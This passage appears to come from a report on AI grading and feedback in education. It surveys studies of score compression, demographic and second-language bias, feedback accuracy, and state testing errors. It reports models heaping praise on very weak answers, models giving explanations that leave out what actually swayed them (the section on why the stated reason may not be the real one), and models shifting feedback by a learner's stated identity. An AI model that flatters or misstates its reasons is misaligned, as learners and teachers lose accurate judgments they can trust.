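which gives a slope of about 0.67. That is mild compression. In the psychology assignments from three UK universities, the slopes were between 0.25 and 0.3. With a slope of 0.3, GPT-4o would have given Asian American students an average of just under 3.0, lower than what they actually got. GPT-4o also clearly avoided the top of the scale. Humans gave 732 essays a 6 and GPT-4o gave only three. Compression could therefore account for the whole of the extra penalty, without any special treatment of Asian American writing.

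A reader of the article calculated from ETS's table that GPT-4o's marks were 73% of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. All three groups lost about 0.9 points, so the human marks must have averaged roughly 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students and 3.9 for white students. With a slope of 0.67, white students should then have lost about 0.2 points more than the other two groups. If the reader's figures are right, Black and Hispanic students therefore did slightly worse than compression alone would predict.

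Comparing the AI's marks on essays that got the same human mark would help to show whether the AI is biased. Noise in the human marks would make Asian American students look favoured in this comparison, because they are the strongest group. If they still got lower AI marks than other students, that would be good evidence of real bias.

Earlier grading programs often erred the other way, giving Asian and Asian American students higher marks than humans did. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which ETS's e-rater did this on an English test for test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A BERT-based program from a 2021 competition did the same with Asian American students' answers. Automated grading therefore doesn't consistently penalise these students, and a school would have to check how its own grader treats them.

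### Smaller gaps, and studies that found none

Kwako and Ormerod tested a different kind of grader on essays from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They trained XLNet, a language model from the same generation as BERT, on human marks and then had it grade 10,356 other essays. To test whether equal work received equal marks, they weighted the data to compare students with the same human mark.

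XLNet favoured girls over boys by 0.06 standard deviations and white students over Black students by 0.07. The human marks already favoured girls and white students, so XLNet slightly widened existing differences. Asian American students got marks 0.07 standard deviations higher than those of white students with the same human mark.

All these differences are in the direction that noise in the human marks would produce. The QWK between PERSUADE's two human markers is 0.745, so the average of their marks would have a reliability of about 0.85. By the formula above, if human markers scored girls 0.4 standard deviations higher than boys, that would be enough to make a perfect grader appear to favour girls by 0.06. Kwako and Ormerod did not adjust for this, so their figures may overstate the program's unfairness.

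In March 2025 the Learning Agency, an American education organisation, published *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o grade about 5,200 essays held back from the public version of ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 school essays that the agency had helped to assemble. Unlike the ETS researchers, they gave the model a sample essay for each score and told it how common each score was.

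Burleigh and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o showed minimal bias. Its average mark for each group was close to the human average. Its marks for Black students were 0.71 standard deviations below its marks for Asian American students, but the human marks showed a similar pattern. Differences by gender, family income and status as an English learner were smaller. GPT-4o gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s, which the researchers considered a bigger problem than bias.

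However, they counted a difference as meaningful only if it was at least half a standard deviation, more than three times the 0.15 that testing organisations allow between human and AI marks. They also didn't compare students whose essays were equally good, which they suggest as a next step.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial and open models on essays by learners of English and finds no significant difference between them in fairness by age or race. A school therefore doesn't obviously gain or lose fairness by choosing an open model, but both kinds of model could still be biased.

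*EduFairBench* (Villegas-Ch, Mera-Navarrete and colleagues, 2026) does not compare learner groups, although ASAP 2.0, one of its sources, includes demographic information. It does provide more evidence of score compression. When GPT-4.1-mini graded 1,000 of the essays, its most common errors were turning a 4 into a 3 and a 2 into a 3.

These studies are only partly independent of one another. ETS, Kwako and Ormerod, and the study of first language described below all used PERSUADE essays, and ASAP 2.0 shares some of PERSUADE's topics. Nearly everything known about race and AI grading therefore comes from American school essays on a few dozen questions.

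### Writers working in a second language

Suppose a trainee who is still learning English answers the tank question like this: "Not go inside. Air is maybe bad and you fall also. Call help." This makes the same points as the "Get help" answer, so it should get the same mark under the rubric.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can grade the content of an answer without penalising its language. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English.

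| Change to the essay | Marks lost with Llama 3.3 | Marks lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong, the changes made little difference. The only significant loss in these two subjects was 0.40 marks, for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen.

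Comparing versions of the same answer avoids the problem of noisy human marks. But nobody marked the altered essays by hand, and slang can weaken an argument as well as change its tone, so part of the penalty may have been deserved. The study also used only 20 essays in each version, all written by the researchers, and both models were much less capable than the best available when it appeared in March 2026. Even so, the results give trainers good reason not to rely on telling a model to ignore style.

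Real learners' answers show a similar problem in science, where the quality of the English shouldn't affect the mark. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) reports that models trained on answers to the California Science Test tended to mark English learners too low even when they knew as much as other students. Adding computer-generated answers to the training data reduced this error for high-scoring English learners about as much as adding more real answers did.

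The largest study of first-language bias is Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays to grade 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. There were 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only each essay's band (low, medium or high), not its exact human mark.

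Within each band assigned by human graders, the model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model moved up 52% of the European group's low-band essays, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

The make-up of the training data doesn't seem to explain the differences in marking. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, but the model marked Korean speakers relatively low and Spanish speakers relatively high.

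Gayed points out that the wide bands may explain part of the gap. Human markers put 43% of the European group's essays in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's. A medium-band essay by a European-language speaker is therefore more likely to be near the top of the band. If marks in each group follow a normal distribution, this would create a gap of about 0.1 points in the medium band. Noise in the human marks, with a reliability of 0.8, would raise that gap to about 0.17. By this rough calculation, about half of the 0.33-point gap comes from the wide bands and the noise. The rest could be bias, or a difference in quality that the calculation misses.

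### Less-resourced languages, dialect and disability

LLMs learn mostly from English text, so they may grade answers in other languages less accurately. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, had GPT-4o grade all 1,016 Finnish-language answers to a question from the autumn 2023 session of Finland's national school-leaving exam. The geography question, about types of rainfall, was worth up to 15 points. GPT-4o's marks were within two points of the official ones for 75% of answers. They were too high more than twice as often as too low, so GPT-4o didn't mark the Finnish answers harshly overall.

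The researchers then translated answers into English and had GPT-4o grade them again, after which 85% of marks were within two points. This probably overstates the benefit of English. They translated only the 254 answers that GPT-4o had misgraded by three points or more, so the marks for the other 762, which were already within two points, had no chance to get worse. Grading all 1,016 answers in both languages would be a fair comparison. If English does help, the difference would matter most in an exam that learners can take in more than one language, because some would get less accurate marks than others.

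The evidence on dialect is indirect. The informal answers that Jadhav and colleagues wrote contain slang and contractions, which is not the same as a dialect with its own grammar, such as African American English. A grader that takes nearly two marks off an essay for slang might well penalise a dialect too, but the experiment didn't test this.

Kwako and Ormerod found that XLNet scored students with a recorded disability 0.07 standard deviations lower than other students with the same human mark. On one question, about community service, the difference was 0.35. They don't report either difference as statistically significant, and noise could have contributed to both. The data don't record the type of disability, so a student with dyslexia and a student who uses a wheelchair are in the same group, although only the first is likely to have unusual spelling. An average for the whole group could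 hide a large penalty for some of its members.

### Why hiding names isn't enough

Many universities remove names from work before staff mark it. This could help with AI graders too, because what the prompt says about a learner may affect the model's marking. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with the race, family income and type of school in the description. Comments can also change with the learner's stated identity, as the next section explains.

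But hiding a name doesn't change the writing. In the ETS study, GPT-4o had no information about race, and the differences between groups still appeared. A grader that takes marks off for missing articles will penalise speakers of languages that have no articles, even without identifying the writer's background.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's ability to recognise a writer's background is linked to biased marks. The researchers had GPT-4o guess the gender and first language of the students who wrote 5,592 essays in the PERSUADE corpus, and grade the same essays in separate sessions.

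GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about the student's gender for roughly nine essays in ten. It almost always gave a definite answer about first language, and 75% to 87% of these answers were right, depending on the essay question. Always guessing "native" would have been right more often on five of the six questions, because more than 92% of the students were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that only on the question about distance learning, where it was right about 86% of the time and 75% of students were native speakers. Kwako and Ormerod similarly found that the features XLNet used for scoring contained little information about most students' backgrounds, but could be used to identify English learners well on the distance learning question.

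When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's first language, its errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers, on a scale from 1 to 6. When it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. Gender made almost no difference to the marks.

This doesn't show that recognising a non-native writer causes the error. The essays that GPT-4o recognised probably had the most noticeable non-native features, and those features could have affected the marks directly. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the larger errors were harsher or more generous marks. Yang and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language.

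Race seems to be much harder to infer from an essay. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), an ETS study, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were poor at it. The researchers also had the models write new essays in the style of under-represented groups and added them to a grading program's training data. Adding these essays could reduce bias, as measured by the SMD, even when the model had guessed the original writers' race wrongly. The benefit may therefore come partly from the added variety in the training essays, rather than from accurate imitation of any group.

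### When the human marks are biased

All the comparisons with human marks depend on the human marks being fair. If human markers give one group two points too few, an AI grader that does the same will pass the test of equal gaps, and one that marks the group correctly will fail it. A program trained on those human marks will repeat the error. Calibrating a grader on an anchor set can also copy bias from the human marks if a school calculates a separate correction for each group.

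It is hard to tell how much of a gap in marks between groups is unfair. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) examined human marks for persuasive essays by American school students. Students from richer families scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its argument, then used statistical models of the human marks to predict each version's mark. They attribute 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to different marking standards for the two groups.

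On these figures, different standards account for only about 0.03 points, while style accounts for 0.17. The style effect would be legitimate in a writing exam, but not in a history exam that is supposed to reward only knowledge and argument. An AI grader that matched the human marks perfectly would reproduce the effect in both exams. The split assumes that the LLM changed only the style, but a rewrite that makes an argument clearer may also make it better.

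Testing organisations use differential item functioning analysis, which relies less on the human marks for the answers in question. They match learners on their results in other parts of the test, then check whether one group does unexpectedly badly on a particular question. Casabianca and colleagues suggest running this analysis once with human marks and once with AI marks. If a group falls behind only with the AI marks, the AI grader is the likely cause. If it falls behind with both, the question or the human marking may be at fault. The method needs other questions that are fair, and PERSUADE has none, so Kwako and Ormerod couldn't tell whether XLNet was more or less fair than the human markers.

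## Is the written feedback accurate, useful and even-handed?

LLMs can write comments that are mostly accurate and that students often rate as highly as a teaching assistant's. In randomised trials, such comments help learners improve the work they are revising, but there is little sign that they do much better on the next task. The comments can also change when the prompt describes the learner, even if the answer is identical.

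A good comment describes the answer accurately, explains the mark, gives the learner something to act on and improves later work. A comment can do some of these things but not others, and student satisfaction surveys don't directly measure any of them.

### One answer, two comments

Suppose a trainee answers the tank question: "The air could be bad and I might pass out too. I'd shout for help, then hold a wet cloth over my mouth and go in to pull them out." This earns three marks under the rubric, for the air, the risk of collapsing and raising the alarm. Here are two invented comments on this answer.

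> **2 out of 5.** Good effort! You recognise that the air may be dangerous and you raise the alarm. You lost marks because you didn't explain that a rescuer could collapse too. Add more detail next time.

> **You scored 3 out of 5.** You're right about the air and about passing out, and shouting for help earns the third mark. But going in isn't safe, even with a wet cloth, because the cloth can't supply oxygen or stop most poisonous gases. Who could go in safely, and with what equipment? How would you keep other people out?

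The two-mark comment would convince anyone who hadn't read the answer, because its reasons fit the mark. But the trainee did write "I might pass out too", so the error it describes doesn't exist, and the mark it supports wrongly fails them. "Good effort" and "Add more detail" would suit almost any answer. Worst of all, the comment doesn't mention the trainee's misconception about the wet cloth, which could kill them.

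Even the correct mark wouldn't reveal that misconception. Three marks is a pass, so a trainee who saw only the mark could go back to work believing a wet cloth would protect them.

### How often the comments are wrong

In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam and got comments from GPT-4, which had been given the lecturers' correct answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, found errors in about 7% of the 2,389 comments, an average of two or three per student. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error, which raises the figure. But only one of them read every comment, and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so they may have missed some errors.

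Accuracy has improved since the first studies. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which half of GPT-3.5's explanations of faulty student programs contained at least one incorrect statement.

AI systems sometimes misread the learner's answer, contradict themselves within a comment, or make mistakes about the subject matter, according to *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025). Learners can often spot a comment that overlooks something they wrote, but they are less likely to notice when a comment calls a wrong answer right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research from 2023 that found the second error particularly harmful for that reason.

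### Missed misconceptions and praise for weak work

A comment can be accurate and still leave out the most important problem. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, October 2026) compares instructors' comments with those of three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) on 3,041 computer science answers from a Spanish university. The table covers the weakest answers, which instructors gave 0 to 2 marks out of 10.

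| Comments on the weakest answers | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Point out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Include praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The instructors diagnosed misunderstandings much better than the models did, but the models were much better at suggesting a next step. The models' tone was positive even for very poor answers, while the instructors' tone became more positive as the marks rose. A student who scored 1 out of 10 could therefore read an AI comment and still have little idea how poor the answer was.

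The gap in diagnosis may be smaller than it looks. Zhao and colleagues classified comments by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they would have missed comments that corrected a mistake without using those words. The models' comments were also less than half as long as the instructors'. The models might identify more misunderstandings if the prompt asked for them directly, but the researchers didn't test this.

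The models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology. These scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so a student can't learn much from scoring lower for terminology than for reasoning. The instructors gave only one mark per answer, so it isn't clear whether separate human scores would have been less correlated.

### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

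If an LLM gives the mark first, it then writes a comment that fits that mark. After writing "2 out of 5", it is far more likely to mention a missing point than to say that the answer earned three. If the LLM writes the comment first, the comment can influence the mark, but other things in the prompt may influence both without appearing in the comment. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for persuasive explanations that cite features that didn't cause the decision.

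Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give reasons. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels to see whether this irrelevant detail affected the choice. When the texts were explanations of factual questions, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points. When the texts were creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons.

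Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, but the labels still changed their choices. These models are old, and the texts weren't learners' answers. Still, a teacher who checked GPT-4o's written reasons for bias would have found no sign of it.

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models score transcripts of mathematics lessons and, in a separate prompt, list the ten sentences that mattered most to the score. To test these explanations, they deleted the listed sentences one at a time and had the models score the transcript again. If those sentences had determined the score, deleting them should have changed it clearly, but the effect was limited and inconsistent. The transcripts were long, so some remaining sentences may have shown the same thing as the deleted ones.

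A teacher can run a similar check on a single mark. If the AI's feedback attributes lost marks to a missing example, the teacher can add one and have the AI regrade the answer several times. If the mark doesn't rise, the missing example probably wasn't the reason.

### How AI comments compare with human ones

*Automated assignment grading with large language models* (Poličar, Špendl and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with bioinformatics students at the University of Ljubljana in 2024–25. The researchers randomly assigned the students' answers to teaching assistants or to one of six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The students didn't know who or what had written each comment. Across 1,527 ratings, they generally scored the models' comments as highly as the teaching assistants'.

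Students tended to prefer the models' comments on correct answers, where the assistants often wrote little more than "ok". On wrong answers, where a comment can teach more, the models had no advantage, and Nvidia's version of Llama got more low ratings than the assistants. The models had detailed rubrics and up to ten graded examples per question, so comments from a simpler prompt might be worse.

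Chen and colleagues compared comments by OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 answers that described what a piece of code does. Three researchers scored the comments. Good comments had to acknowledge what was right, identify a flaw and guide the student without revealing the answer, all in a conversational tone. o1 did better than the assistants on average, although one assistant often wrote the best comment. When an LLM did the scoring, it rated its own comments more highly than the researchers had. Studies that rely on LLMs to judge feedback may therefore overstate its quality.

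AI comments tend to be less helpful than those of experienced teachers. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Er, Akçapınar and colleagues in a Java programming course. Students who got an instructor's comments improved their assignments more than those who got GPT-4's. They also found the comments more useful, without knowing who or what had written them. A review, *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, reports that ChatGPT's feedback is often less well prioritized than that of trained raters and can overwhelm students with comments.

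### Better drafts, but little sign of more learning

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 354 economics students at an American university. Teaching assistants commented on first drafts, either on their own or with AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or reject. Each student got one kind of feedback on the first essay and the other kind on the second.

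With AI suggestions, the assistants wrote an average of 286 words per essay instead of 157, but they saved no time. The students' revised drafts scored about five percentage points higher, after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts. Lu and colleagues give the effect size as 0.50, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. But the final drafts' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, and dividing the five-point gain by that gives an effect size closer to 0.3.

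GPT-4o scored the drafts by checking which rubric points they covered. This may have favoured the AI-assisted feedback, because the AI system had generated a suggestion for each point, but the assistants who worked alone had the same rubric. A human expert checked 60 essays and agreed with 85% of GPT-4o's judgements.

The type of feedback made no significant difference on a test after the revision. The analysis compared students with equally good final drafts, which could hide any learning that came from writing a better draft. But any hidden effect would be small, because in the study's data a draft that was five points better went with only about half a point more on the test.

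Chen and colleagues describe four earlier trials that show a similar pattern. Meyer and colleagues tested feedback on school essays, and Kinder and colleagues tested feedback on trainee teachers' reasoning. The other two trials, one by Pankiewicz and Baker and one by Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, tested feedback on programming.

| Trial | Comparison | With the feedback | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
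| Meyer and colleagues, 2024 (459 pupils) | GPT-3.5 or no feedback | Slightly better revisions | No significant difference on a new essay |
| Kinder and colleagues, 2025 (269 trainees) | GPT-4 or one fixed text by experts | More time spent on the feedback | Slightly better justifications on a new case, equally accurate decisions |
| Pankiewicz and Baker, 2025 (248 students) | Standard error messages with or without GPT-4o | Less confusion and frustration | Faster work, no difference in scores |
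| Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025 (257 students) | Standard error messages with or without GPT-4 | Higher scores, less getting stuck | Almost no benefit left |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 (354 students) | Assistants with or without AI suggestions | Better revisions | No difference on a test |

One possible reason is that learners can follow a suggestion without understanding it. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, that revising one essay gives learners only one chance to practise each idea. If too little practice is the problem, more tasks with feedback should help, but if learners are just following suggestions, more feedback might make them more dependent on it.

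Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, don't settle whether students learn more from AI or human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) covers 41 studies with 4,813 students and finds no significant difference in learning. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.60. AI feedback could be slightly worse than human feedback or considerably better, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they are equal.

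*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) pools 33 studies from 2011 to 2024 and finds an average gain of 0.36 standard deviations in writing. Much of that evidence concerns older tools, and the gains from ChatGPT were not significant. Little of the improvement carried over to new writing tasks. Published averages may be too high because studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which combines 67 meta-analyses of AI in education generally, estimates that correcting for this reduces the average effect to 0.20, about a third of its uncorrected size.

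### The same essay with a different description of its writer

Hiding a learner's name doesn't make marks fair, as the previous section showed. Comments raise a related problem, because the makers of many feedback tools promise to personalise them. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, March 2026) tested how models use information about a learner.

The Stanford researchers used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half arguing that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher. The researchers asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". The models then commented on each essay 12 more times, each time with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The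 student has a learning disability designation." This produced 31,200 sets of comments.

For each description, the researchers found the 20 words that best distinguished its comments from those in a comparison group. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian with white, female with male, unmotivated with motivated, and low with high achievement. For English learners and students with a learning disability, the comparison group was the comments written without any description. The last column shows the share of words in the comments that came from each list, before and after adding the description. These shares leave out common words and words about the essay topic.

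| Description | More common | Less common | Share of words from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | great, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, cultural | evidence, argument, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, unclear | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, explain, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |
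| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | clarity, strengthen, nuanced | 5.8% → 10.1% |
| Learning disability | help, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, argument | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| English learner | spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Low achievement | error, grammar, unclear | compelling, nuanced, depth | 10.6% → 13.0% |

Students got more praise when the prompt described them as Black, female or unmotivated. One comment to a girl began "I love your confidence". Comments to white, male and motivated students focused more on evidence, reasoning and precision. Hispanic students and English learners got more language correction and less advice about their arguments. In Tan and colleagues' word list, "spelling", "correct" and "grammar" were less common in comments to Black students than in comments to white ones, so the list is weak support for their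 claim that comments to Black students were also written as if the students had weak English.

Some of these shifts are large in proportion but small in absolute terms. The share of words from the list for Black students nearly tripled, but only to about 3%. The researchers chose each list because its words had become more common with that description, so some increase was inevitable, and the shares show the size of the shift without independently testing it. The words for race and gender also depended on the topic. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both essay questions, although many of the others were close in meaning.

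When the researchers identified learners only by a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A school could therefore reduce the problem by keeping descriptions of learners out of the prompt. That may be difficult if the feedback tool automatically draws on student records. None of the four models was close to the best available by the end of 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

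### Help or lowered expectations?

The researchers requested some adaptation by asking the models to address the student's needs. A good teacher might use shorter sentences for a student with a learning disability, or encourage an unmotivated one before criticising. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback may be better than ignoring who the learner is, provided that the teaching approach is explicit and somebody is accountable for it.

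They object that the models' feedback changed in content as well as tone. The essays were identical, so a weak argument was equally weak however its writer was described. If the feedback points it out to only some students, the others lose a chance to improve. Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, told The Hechinger Report of a worry that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn". Human teachers can do the same, and Tan and colleagues cite research on teachers who gave minority students more praise and less criticism.

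The case for extra language correction is also weaker because its benefits may not last. In *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, gains in grammar and spelling had disappeared by the later follow-up, while gains in structure and content lasted. If that holds for English learners, replacing advice on arguments with grammar corrections gives up the more lasting benefit.

However, Tan and colleagues counted words and read examples. They didn't have students revise their essays, so nobody knows whether the warmer comments would lead students to do more work or the narrower ones would lead them to learn less. A trial could randomly assign students to receive adapted or unadapted comments and compare their next essays. Until then, a school could let its tool adapt the tone of comments but require it to raise the same main problems in an essay no matter who wrote it.

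### Whether learners trust AI feedback, and whether to tell them

Learners often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a comment. In a small German study that Chen and colleagues describe, 13 of the 22 students who guessed the source got it right, little better than chance. According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, students in a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues (2026) lowered their ratings of AI comments after learning the source, especially for genuineness. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments from outside education, in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI.

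Some learners trust AI feedback. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites one study in which learners trusted it more than a teacher's, and another in which preferences were evenly split. In Ljubljana, students' average agreement that LLM grading was appropriate rose from 3.2 out of 5 before the course to over 4 afterwards, though only 42 answered the survey. They still wanted to be able to ask for a human review. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were happy to use an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted.

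Since disclosure can lower ratings, a teacher might be tempted not to tell students that AI wrote their feedback. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), engineering teacher Steven Swanson describes a student who was grateful for an encouraging comment and had redone an assignment because of it. Swanson's tool had written and sent the comment without Swanson seeing it. The comment was accurate, but the student believed that a teacher had read the assignment. In April 2026, Swanson removed the tool's ability to send comments automatically.

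Not telling students about AI use also carries a risk if they find out. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher always told students about AI use, while another expected them to dismiss the feedback as unhelpful. The only student interviewed cared more about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. This student accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading, but said that discovering undisclosed use would be a reason to seek help from someone else. One student is very little evidence, but the answer suggests that a disclosure should explain the teacher's role as well as the AI's. Swanson recommends telling students that AI drafts the comments and marks and that the teacher reviews them, and advises against the vague statement that "AI may be used".

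## What happens to learners when a wrong mark counts?

A wrong mark does the most harm when it puts a learner on the wrong side of a cut score. Economists have found that students who just miss an important grade can do worse for years than equally able students who just reach it. None of that research involved AI graders, but a college that rejects a student for a low grade doesn't usually know how the grade was decided. Several American states use software to score written answers on state tests, and people found some of the errors only by reading the answers.

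### From a mark to a decision

A cut score may decide whether a learner passes, graduates or moves to a different class. The harm from a wrong mark depends on the size of the error and on how close the learner's total is to the cut score. If essay marks count one for one towards that total, a grader that wrongly takes one mark off an essay fails only learners who should have scored exactly the cut score, while one that takes off six fails everyone who should have passed with five or fewer marks to spare.

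In Texas, a couple of points can decide whether a student graduates or has to do extra remedial hours the next year, according to Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability. In Mississippi, a testing company got most of the state's preliminary results wrong in 2024. The corrected results showed that some students had met the graduation requirements after all, and they graduated in the summer, Our Tupelo (2024) reported. This was an ordinary scoring error rather than a known AI failure, but an AI error that delayed a diploma would cause a student the same problems.

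A mark that is too high can also do harm. A learner who needed extra help may not get it, and where a course has limited places, someone else may lose a place.

### Massachusetts, 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some preliminary state test scores didn't fit the essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge found that the scores on two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it 6. Essays in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to four points for ideas and three for language, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

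The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays. The score distributions of randomly selected batches were also reviewed again. The department told Boston.com that the problem had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays and was resolved in early August (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). Families usually get full reports in the autumn, so the correction probably came before most of them saw a score.

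The department said only that a temporary "technical issue" caused the errors, so the software may have either misjudged the essays or failed to process them properly. A 0 for an essay worth 6 looks more like a processing failure than harsh marking. The errors of one and two points are harder to interpret, because two human markers could easily differ by that much.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The department said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, or 145 to 290 students in total. But 1,400 misscored essays would mean about five to ten per student. "One or two" may describe a typical district, with a few large districts accounting for most of the essays, but nobody has confirmed this.

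### Why the averages didn't show it

About one essay in 536 was wrong. Even if every affected essay had lost six points, the average score across the state would have fallen by only

$$\frac{1{,}400 \times 6}{750{,}000} \approx 0.011 \text{ points}$$

Nobody would notice a change of a hundredth of a point. The pupil in Lowell lost six.

Humans also scored 10% of the essays as a check on the software. If the errors were spread at random, the 75,000 essays that humans checked should have included about 140 of them. That number would barely change the overall agreement rate, since people and software disagree about many more essays than that for ordinary reasons. Somebody would have had to look at the individual essays where the two scores differed most to find the fault. The errors may instead have been concentrated in batches that the check mostly missed. Crocker-Roberge said that checking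 one essay in ten might not yet be enough for high-stakes results.

The teacher in Lowell had both the essay and the score, and knew what a good essay looked like. A pupil who sees only a total, or a parent who has never read the rubric, is much less likely to spot the same error.

### Texas: who asks for a second look?

Texas began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023 for written answers on STAAR, its state school tests. A redesign had given the tests six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state would need fewer than 2,000 temporary human scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before. The engine scored most of the answers without human review.

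If a parent or school doubts a score, the district can ask for a human to rescore the answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests about reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, but the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from roughly one in three to about one in five. The share may have fallen because districts started sending in less certain cases as the process became better known.

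Districts in Texas choose which answers to send for review, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of all scores in the state are too low. Suppose an engine marks 100,000 answers and scores 1,000 of them too low. Teachers send 2,000 suspicious scores for review, including 600 of those 1,000. Human reviewers then raise 30% of the scores they see, although only 1% of all scores were too low. The other 400 learners keep a mark that is too low because nobody questioned it.

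By the state's own figure, fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers had their scores changed in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's report. This figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts every answer that nobody rescored as correctly marked. A random sample of answers, rescored by people who couldn't see the first mark, would give a much better estimate than either figure.

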